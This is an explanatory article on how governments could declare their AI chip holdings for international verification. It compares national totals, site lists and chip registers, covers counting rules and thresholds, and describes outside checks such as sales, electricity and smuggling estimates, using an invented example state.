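# Declaring state AI compute: national totals, site lists and chip-by-chip registers

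## What a compute declaration is

A compute declaration is a formal statement by a state of how much artificial intelligence (AI) hardware it holds. A government may make one to the public, to a single rival or to an international inspectorate. The hardware consists of AI chips, specialised processors such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU that train and run AI models. Developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster, and a data center is a building that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, a figure from the research group Epoch AI.

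People in the field call this computing power "compute". It is one of three ingredients of an AI system, alongside data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges it the easiest of the three to govern. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, power and cool, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or code without leaving much trace. Few companies can make chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

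### Why a state might declare, and why military chips matter

Harack and colleagues describe two routes from AI competition to war. An arms race can grow so expensive that fighting looks cheaper than continuing it, and a state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can. Uncertainty about the other side's hardware plausibly makes both worse. Rivals might therefore prefer to agree on limits, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, because both do well if both hold back and each does badly if it alone holds back. Neither has much reason to start unless it can detect cheating and respond to it. A declaration gives the other side a claim definite enough to test, though it does not detect cheating by itself.

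An important part of a compute declaration is state compute, meaning AI chips that a government owns or has reserved for its use, including those of its military and intelligence services. If two rivals declared every commercial data center but left out state compute, each would know a good deal about the other's companies but little about the machines most likely to be used against it. The same H100 can serve a chatbot or support a cyber operation, so an undeclared military cluster could do the work that an agreement forbids. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an inspector who looked only at public AI products would miss disinformation farms, cyberattack systems and unsafe research. Exempting state compute would also give a government somewhere to put chips that it didn't want to declare.

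Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, though not an encouraging one, for leaving the military out of a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that cover only civilian material and facilities which those states choose to offer. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, one purpose was to allay fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. A partial declaration can serve that purpose, but it cannot show rival military powers how much compute each other has, which a limit on AI between them would require.

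### Three levels of detail

The least detailed declaration is a national total, which gives one figure, or a few, for all the compute covered. The state and numbers in the examples below are invented.

> State compute on 1 January 2027: 240,000 H100-equivalents
> Of which military and intelligence: 90,000 H100-equivalents

A state can add up the capacity of different chip models in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. A site list breaks the national total down by facility, usually with a location and a capacity for each.

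> Site 7, Eastport naval base: 30,000 H100-equivalents
> Site 8, Millbrook national laboratory: 45,000 H100-equivalents

A serial register has one entry per chip, with its unique identifier, model and location.

> Serial 1653-004817, NVIDIA H100, Site 7, rack 14
> Serial 1653-004818, NVIDIA H100, Site 7, rack 14

If all three cover the same holdings, the register adds up to the site list and the site list adds up to the national total. They differ in how easily a rival can catch a false declaration. Suppose a defector reveals a warehouse with 5,000 chips in it. If the government has declared only a national total, the discovery doesn't show that the total is false. The government can answer that its 240,000 chips already include these, and the rival would have to count all the others to show otherwise. With a site list, the rival can check whether the warehouse is on it. With a register,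 an inspector at a legitimate site can read the number off a single chip and, if the register doesn't contain it, have evidence of an omission. Baker and colleagues treat a chip registry as one possible format for declaring who owns what, which they don't consider strictly necessary but expect to make verification easier.

### Correctness, completeness and proving a negative

A declaration is correct if everything the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. If a site list says Site 7 holds 30,000 H100-equivalents when it holds 22,000, the list is incorrect. If the list omits Site 9, it is incomplete, even if every line on it is accurate. Leaving a site out of a national total makes the figure itself false, so the total is both incomplete and incorrect.

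The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks on states' nuclear material. The IAEA (2013) told its board that it has both the right and the obligation to verify both under comprehensive safeguards agreements. According to an IAEA training course, checks on correctness give assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and checks on completeness give assurance that no undeclared material exists.

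In 1991 the world discovered that Iraq had a clandestine weapons effort, part of which it had concealed inside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA (2015) later concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that its inspections had worked well on declared material and facilities but that it had been poorly equipped to find undeclared ones. It began a programme of reforms at the end of 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which inspectors get more information and can visit more places. South Africa posed a different problem because it had just joined the system with a large existing programme. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the country's first inventory was complete, which led to the IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* (1992). A state that declares its AI chips for the first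 time would be in much the same position, with years of accumulated stock and no earlier baseline to compare it with.

Completeness is much harder to confirm because of what Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but a state that lacks the capability can only gather evidence that makes its claim more believable. The same is true of chips. An inspector can confirm that a listed chip exists by checking the rack, but confirming that no unlisted chip exists would in principle mean looking everywhere else.

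Sampling makes correctness even easier to test than completeness. If one entry in twenty on a register were false, sixty random checks would find at least one false entry with a probability of about 95 percent (one minus 0.95 to the power of 60), even if the register were very long. But nobody can randomly sample the chips that a state left off, because there is no list of them.

In practice verifiers work around this. According to Harack and colleagues, they base their checks on what has been declared, because those claims are concrete and finite in number, and search in parallel for omissions and inconsistencies. The supply of chips is also finite, so the more chips verifiers can account for, the fewer could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten show how many can be accounted for with public data. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, attributed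 about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and attributed 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but the limit is far above the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set as the threshold for "large-scale" compute.

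The subtraction works only if the production figures are complete. A secret factory would make them too low, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert production of frontier chips infeasible today. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which deliberately covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15 percent of the world's frontier chips.

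### What a rival can see without permission

Some of the evidence comes from cooperative checks, in which the declaring state gives others access to its sites or records. The START I nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The rest comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools. These need no help from the observed state, and arms control treaties commonly forbid the parties to interfere with these tools.

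Checking a site's declared contents generally takes the declaring state's cooperation, because satellite images cannot show serial numbers or distinguish 30,000 chips in a hall from 25,000. Finding undeclared sites depends much more on a rival's own intelligence, since a government that has hidden a cluster will not reveal its location.

Finding big facilities looks manageable. In their model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centers are. Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look like the rooftop units on a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container.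 These figures assume that nobody has tried to disguise the site. If someone has, Koopmanschap and Barten write, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They also note that the 10-megawatt floor rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a rival should expect its own intelligence to confirm the big entries on a site list but leave real doubt about whether small sites are missing from it.

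### Stock is not use

All three kinds of declaration describe a stock. They state how much hardware there is and perhaps where it is, but not what it is used for. A chip's entry in the register is the same whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a model that the agreement prohibits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, make a similar distinction for exported chips, with separate checks on where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. A stock declaration gives the location if it identifies sites and the holder if it names one, but it never gives the use.

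Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use, which would include model weights, training data and code, and are far more sensitive. They divide verification into four subgoals, and a stock declaration helps with two of them.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | What a stock declaration contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared uses of compute happened as described | Nothing directly |
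| 1.B | Those uses comply with the rules | Nothing |
| 2.A | Declared clusters did no large-scale work that went undeclared | The capacity that the declared work has to add up to |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | The list to compare any discovery with |

Subgoal 2.A is a bookkeeping exercise that subtracts declared use from the total chip-hours available, so it needs a trustworthy count of the chips. A declared cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the chips were busy throughout, and the state's declared training runs and other work account for 15 million of those hours, the other 6.6 million need explaining.

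Subgoal 2.B depends mostly on the first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through the declarations that states make when they join an agreement. If inspectors then track every new chip from the factory onward, they need to search only for chips that states left out of their first declarations, though those chips stay unmonitored until someone finds them.

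Baker and colleagues add that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheating state will choose the easiest way to evade it. Even with a flawless inventory, a state could break the rules on declared chips if no one checked how they were used. It could also evade close monitoring of declared sites by using an undeclared one, if no one checked that the declaration was complete.

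### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international regime appears to oblige states to declare their AI compute. The most prominent recent diplomacy, between the United States and China, has dealt with other matters. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence"). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent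 says* (2026). None of the reported terms requires either government to disclose a chip count or a site. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the September dialogue must not drift toward global governance and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and found some form of chip location registry in seven. Export controls may provide the nearest thing to a working check. Avellar and Grunewald examine methods the US government could put in place within about a year to verify the location of exported chips, and suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. These methods would cover the chips the US government had licensed for sale abroad, but not the chips it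 holds itself.

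## Deciding which chips and which holders to count

Without rules on what to include, two honest officials could count the same government's AI chips and reach totals more than a third apart. Before a state declares anything, the drafters of an agreement therefore have to define the unit of counting, the smallest cluster that counts, whose chips count as the state's, and the date of the count. Vague wording also makes it easier for a state that cheats to defend an omission as a fair reading of the text.

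An invented country, State A, will serve as the running example. Its government holds 200,000 H100-equivalents at eight sites.

| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Together |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| A2 and A3 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| A4 to A7 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| A8 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

These figures are based on 128,000 physical chips. Of these, 80,000 are H100-class and count as 1 each, and 48,000 are newer and count as 2.5 each.

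### The unit

A plain count of chips would treat State A's newer chips as equal to its older ones. H100-equivalents avoid this, and the conversion uses a measure from US export controls called Total Processing Performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US export control agency, defines it for each processing unit on a chip:

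> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each one as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

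An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing any other chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its rating in H100-equivalents.

Chips generally process shorter numbers faster, so the rule multiplies speed by bit length to correct for this. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's number formats give different scores, the highest score counts. Some chips can also skip zeros in the data, which can double their advertised speed, but the rule uses the ordinary ("dense") figure.

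Taking a chip's highest score can change a national total. Suppose State A's newer chip performs 1,978 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 9,890 trillion at 4 bits. It counts as two H100s by 16-bit speed, but as 2.5 by its TPP of 39,560. State A would have 176,000 H100-equivalents by the first method and 200,000 by the second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the "MIRI draft"), defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. These definitions match for an H100 but can differ for other chips. Drafters would do better to choose one method and attach a table rating every chip model.

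TPP measures only arithmetic speed. A fast chip can sit idle while waiting for data from its memory or other chips in the cluster. NVIDIA's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. US regulators have started to account for these limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review for export to China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also report its memory capacity, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) and its peak power.

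The same rule, though, uses TPP alone to add chips up. It limits the combined TPP of a product's exports to China to half of what the maker has shipped to US customers. That seems a reasonable compromise for a compute declaration too, which could total the TPP and list memory and networking in extra columns where it has room.

Any unit will need revising. In 2006 the US government dropped an earlier measure of computer performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the measure had not kept up with computer design and did not distinguish enough between systems built from cheap, widely available processors and specialised systems. TPP replaced a 2022 formula that exporters could calculate in several ways. When the unit changes, a state has to recalculate its old totals in the new unit, or the revision will look like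 a change in its holdings.

### Which chips are AI chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists definitions that an international body would have to agree on, including which chips are relevant to AI, whether consumer graphics cards need an exemption and what counts as a data center. It leaves them open because the answers depend on the agreement's aims and the technology at the time. Baker and colleagues name some awkward cases, such as older AI chips, high-end gaming cards and ordinary processors with powerful AI modules. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. That gives each card a TPP of about 5,200, which is slightly too high for the Bureau of Industry and Security's exemption. The exemption covers chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800.

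The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they consider a cluster's combined capacity and cover the cluster if its chips could be set up to train or run AI. They acknowledge that this may include military and intelligence data centers that do no AI work, and they would allow less intrusive checks there. Leaving such sites out would be worse, since a government could then exempt any cluster by calling it non-AI.

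### How small a cluster to count

In the MIRI draft, a cluster counts if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and don't count, but if there is a third in the same building, all three do. Ten H200s are only 10 H100-equivalents, but they count because they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory in total.

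The number 16 comes largely from training time. Training a model takes some total number of operations, and the time needed is

> time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. They assume that training achieves half of that, or about 10^15 operations per second per chip. Their treaty would require monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

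| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 (monitored) | Time to reach 10^24 (prohibited) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 5,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore reach the monitored level in a week but would need two years to break the ban. Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose not to set the threshold lower partly because small clusters are hard to find.

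They call their numbers best guesses and think the line might have to drop to 8. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the line would have to fall from 16 to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two years to give the same protection. Their treaty would restrict AI research to prevent this, but declaring hardware does not slow algorithmic progress.

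Other proposals set higher thresholds. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, Miotti's regulates clusters from 10^17 operations per second and Aguirre's from 10^18, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Baker and colleagues give no exact cut-off because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. They add that a threshold may be impractical if it is tiny compared with all existing AI compute, because verification has a margin of error. For State A, an uncounted cluster of 50 chips would be well within any such margin.

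The danger of a higher line is how much a state can keep below it.

| Smallest site counted (H100-equivalents) | Sites left out | State A's total |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 16 | None | 200,000 |
| 5,000 | A8 | 196,000 |
| 10,000 | A4 to A8 | 160,000 |
| 50,000 | A2 to A8 | 100,000 |

If the threshold is 10,000, State A can honestly leave a fifth of its compute out of its declaration. The five undeclared sites could also work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each jointly doing a training run that needs 100,000. They expect such distributed training to become practical, and think a state set on cheating could easily afford a 30 percent cost penalty. If State A's five sites lost no efficiency by working together, their 40,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 operations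 in about seven hours.

A high line also gives a state a reason to split up its clusters, which the MIRI draft forbids. If two governments only want to know roughly who has more compute, a line of several hundred H100-equivalents would probably be enough. If they want to ban training above a certain size, they have to derive the line from the training-time arithmetic, even if the result is inconvenient. State A uses the line of 16.

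### Whose chips count

Many arrangements are borderline cases of a government owning chips or reserving them for its use. Suppose, for this comparison only, that A2 is part of a commercial cloud data center reserved for the defence ministry, a contractor runs A3, and A7 is in an allied country. Suppose also that some of A1's chips are still in crates and others no longer work.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | State A's total without it |
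|---|---|---|
| Reserved in a commercial cloud (A2) | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| Run by a contractor (A3) | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| Hosted abroad (A7) | 9,000 | 191,000 |
| In storage (part of A1) | 3,000 | 197,000 |
| Broken (part of A1) | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| All of these | 74,000 | 126,000 |

State A could truthfully declare 126,000 under the narrowest rule and 200,000 under the broadest. The broad rule is safer, because a state could hide chips in any category that a rule excludes.

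**Rented chips.** Daily rentals are harder to classify than long reservations. If a ministry rents 20,000 H100-equivalents for nine days in a 90-day period, its peak is 20,000, its average is 2,000 and its reserved capacity at the end may be zero. Drafters could count chips under any contract that gives the state priority access for more than, say, 90 days, and ask for the peak of shorter rentals separately. This would still miss the commercial chips a government could commandeer in a crisis, which is a good reason to have commercial clusters declared as well.

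For contractors, it is better to ask whose work has first claim on the chips than who owns them, because a company can own a cluster that does only military work. The MIRI draft avoids the issue by covering every large enough cluster in a country's jurisdiction, whoever owns it, and lets private owners keep their chips.

**Chips abroad.** A purely territorial rule would put A7 in the ally's declaration, or in nobody's if the ally hasn't joined. Export officials face a similar problem. In 2023 a commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese users could evade supercomputer controls by renting computing power in other countries, and the Bureau said it shared the concern. Its 2026 rule makes applicants list the intended remote users of the exported chips if those users are in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered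 there. A declaration could use a similar test. The host would list the site and the user would list the same chips in a separate column, so that verifiers could match the entries and count the chips once.

**Stored and broken chips.** Stored chips are idle, but technicians could install them within weeks. The MIRI draft treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise a state could write off chips as broken, repair them and use them somewhere else.

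**Chips in weapons.** Excluding chips installed in weapons makes sense. If State A had 10,000 drones, each with a chip rated at a TPP of 1,600, they would add about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of its total. Declaring them would reveal the size of the drone fleet while barely changing the estimate of State A's AI capacity. The exclusion should cover only chips already installed in a weapon, because otherwise a government could describe a warehouse of chips as drone parts. State A's total of 200,000 H100-equivalents excludes installed weapon chips and includes everything in the table above.

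### The reference date

Every site has to report its holdings as of the same moment, or a chip that moves during the count could appear twice or not at all. State A's date is 1 January 2027. Chips in transit on that day also need a rule, such as that they count as the sender's until the receiver signs for them.

A state may count its chips well before the deadline for filing the count. Under the MIRI draft, states have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit their first inventory and must update it at least every 90 days. If State A were adding 5,000 H100-equivalents a month, a count made on the first day would be about 20,000 too low by the deadline. An inspector who found the extra chips would need delivery records to tell whether State A had acquired them after the count or concealed them. Small sites also need watching because they can grow. One commenter complained to the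 Bureau of Industry and Security that the operator of a Chinese computer below the supercomputer threshold could quietly upgrade it past the threshold.

Announcing the date months ahead gives a state time to move chips out of scope. Negotiators can prevent this by agreeing on a date that has already passed, but the state then has to reconstruct its holdings from records, which may be poor.

### Two test discrepancies

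Two false declarations by State A will serve to compare the levels of detail.

In **Case 1**, State A has a ninth cluster, of 5,000 H100-equivalents, that it has not listed. Its true holding is 205,000, so the declaration is incomplete. If the cluster uses H100s, it draws about 6 megawatts by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, about as much as 5,500 American homes. If it uses the newer chips, it has only 2,000 of them. Either way, it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in 2.3 days. With a reporting line at 10,000, State A would not have had to declare it.

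In **Case 2**, 2,560 of the 128,000 listed chips (2 percent) are missing from their declared sites, so the declaration is incorrect. The missing capacity is 2,560 H100-equivalents if all of the chips are the older model, 6,400 if all are the newer one, and 4,000 if they match the overall mix. State A may have sold the chips, scrapped them without keeping records, or moved them to a hidden site. If it moved them, it would have an undeclared cluster much like the one in Case 1.

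## Declaring a national total

State A's simplest declaration would be one number, 200,000 H100-equivalents. A rival could do little with it. The number has no date, and nothing shows how State A converted its newer chips. A version that outsiders can test needs a few more lines:

| State compute of State A, 1 January 2027 | H100-class chips | Newer chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 60,000 | 32,000 | 140,000 |
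| Military and intelligence | 20,000 | 16,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 48,000 | 200,000 |

> Unit: TPP ÷ 15,824, so that H100-class chips count as 1 and newer chips as 2.5
>
> Stock on 1 January 2026: 142,000 H100-equivalents
>
> Acquired during 2026: 60,000
>
> Destroyed or transferred during 2026: 2,000
>
> Estimated error: 1 percent either way, because two sites counted from delivery records

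The breakdown by chip generation lets other people redo the sum in their own unit, because the chip counts, 80,000 and 48,000, are the same in any unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database behind many public estimates, rates chips by 8-bit speed rather than TPP. The choice rarely matters, but State A's newer chip is rated 2.5 because of its 4-bit speed. If it is only twice as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, it counts as 2 in Epoch's unit, and the total falls to 176,000. An analyst who missed the difference in units could mistake the missing 24,000 for a lie.

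The military row will interest a rival most and also reveals the most, but outsiders can hardly check it. Both rows contain the same models, and a ministry can lend a civil cluster to an intelligence service overnight.

The figures for 2026 link one declaration to the next. Last year's stock, plus acquisitions, minus removals, has to equal this year's stock, and here it does (142,000 + 60,000 − 2,000 = 200,000). State A should also explain its error margin. Even an honest state has one, but a generous margin can also hide undeclared compute. Three percent of 200,000 is 6,000, which would cover the whole undeclared cluster in Case 1.

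### How much AI compute exists

A rival would compare State A's figure with its own estimate. Nobody publishes a census of AI chips, so public researchers also have to estimate, and their work gives some idea of how good a rival's estimate can be.

Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That implies a world stock of about 20 million around the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, by coincidence. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of world capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times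 figures reproduced in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

These numbers change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show it growing 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace holds, the 20 million would pass 50 million around the end of 2026. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which included the 2023 surge, was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1.

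Part of the growth comes from better chips, so a plain chip count would miss it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI also has an index that includes them, and by that measure the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when ordinary capacity grew 2.6-fold.

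### Checking a total from outside

The best-developed method starts with chipmakers' revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales records that Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products in its 2025 fiscal year. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, divides each share by the model's average price, and multiplies the resulting number of chips by the model's rating in H100-equivalents. For the third quarter of 2025, it attributes about $23.3 billion to the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips at the time. At $43,000 each, that makes 541,000 chips, or 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Other manufacturers disclose less, and the error ranges for the same quarter vary with how much each company discloses.

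| Chip (manufacturer) | Estimated sales | 90 percent range | Error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (Nvidia) | 541,000 | 461,000 to 638,000 | −15% to +18% |
| MI300X (AMD) | 46,000 | 28,000 to 67,000 | −39% to +47% |
| Ascend 910C (Huawei) | 150,000 | 125,000 to 175,000 | −17% to +17% |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 575,000 | None given | Unknown |

Epoch AI's range for Huawei is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and advises readers not to take the range too literally. Across the whole database, the top of a typical range is about twice the bottom.

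Component supply is a second source of evidence on chip production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components uses the revenue of TSMC, the main manufacturer, to estimate how many silicon wafers it processed, and also estimates the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If the estimated chip sales would have required more of any component than suppliers made, the sales estimate is too high.

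Estimated sales still have to be divided among owners. Nvidia attributes about half of its data center revenue to its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. Chips are harder to attribute to governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so a cluster that a defence ministry has reserved in a commercial cloud is counted as the company's. The dates are also imprecise, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not start work until weeks or months later.

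If a rival estimated State A's total by subtracting everybody else's chips from the world's supply, the margin of error would be far larger than the total itself. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread seven times State A's entire holding. A country that supplies State A can make a much better estimate, because it can ask its own companies what they sold there.

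Import records are of limited help to outsiders because customs codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out. Analysts have to infer the chips from the value and route of each shipment, then add domestic production. Using an explorer built on customs and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In the ownership figures, Chinese companies hold only about 6 percent (1.16 million out of 20 million). The two measures cover different periods and count different things, so they needn't match, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either as precise. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure opaque.

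Spending data is more useful for checking an existing estimate than for producing a new one. Analysts had attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue to Meta. Epoch AI compared this with Meta's published capital spending and found that, if the share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, even though Meta was building more AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13 percent. For State A, at $25,000 for an H100 and about $40,000 for a newer chip, the declared stock cost roughly $3.9 billion, which should be visible in a public budget over several years. The cluster in Case 1 cost between $80 million and $125 million, depending on the chip model, and could be hidden in a classified budget.

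Electricity is the check that depends least on anyone's accounts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a comparable newer chip, the B200, up to 1,200. The rest of the data center roughly doubles that, according to Epoch AI. State A's calculation goes like this:

> Older chips: 80,000 × 700 watts = 56 megawatts
>
> Newer chips: 48,000 × 1,200 watts = 58 megawatts
>
> With servers, networking and cooling: 114 × 2 = about 227 megawatts

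A rival has to work backwards from megawatts to chips without knowing the mix of chip generations. 227 megawatts would support about 162,000 H100-equivalents if all of State A's chips were the older model, and about 237,000 if all were the newer one. Even if the rival knew State A's electricity use exactly, its estimate could be off by almost 20 percent in either direction. Uncertainty about cooling and idle chips would add to that error. The declared breakdown by generation would remove most of the error caused by not knowing the mix if the rival believed it.

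No rival state will be able to measure the total perfectly. Getting utility records requires someone's cooperation, and other industries also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, along with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Counts of individual data centers are more complete than they used to be, but still partial. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of world compute at 86 sites in September 2026, compared with 15 percent of chips in the older figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used.

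ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pairs a count of supply with an estimate from demand, based on how much compute a country would need to train and serve its known AI models. The demand estimate is a sensible cross-check on companies' compute, but it is far less useful for military and intelligence compute because outsiders don't know what those agencies run.

### Smuggled chips

All these methods work worst on chips that somebody has tried to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range comes from the spread of results in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total.

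One half of the simulation estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains. It starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that capacity comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The model reduces the total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about 25 percent of the volume, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows a range of 10 to 80 percent. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

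The other half covers sales inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

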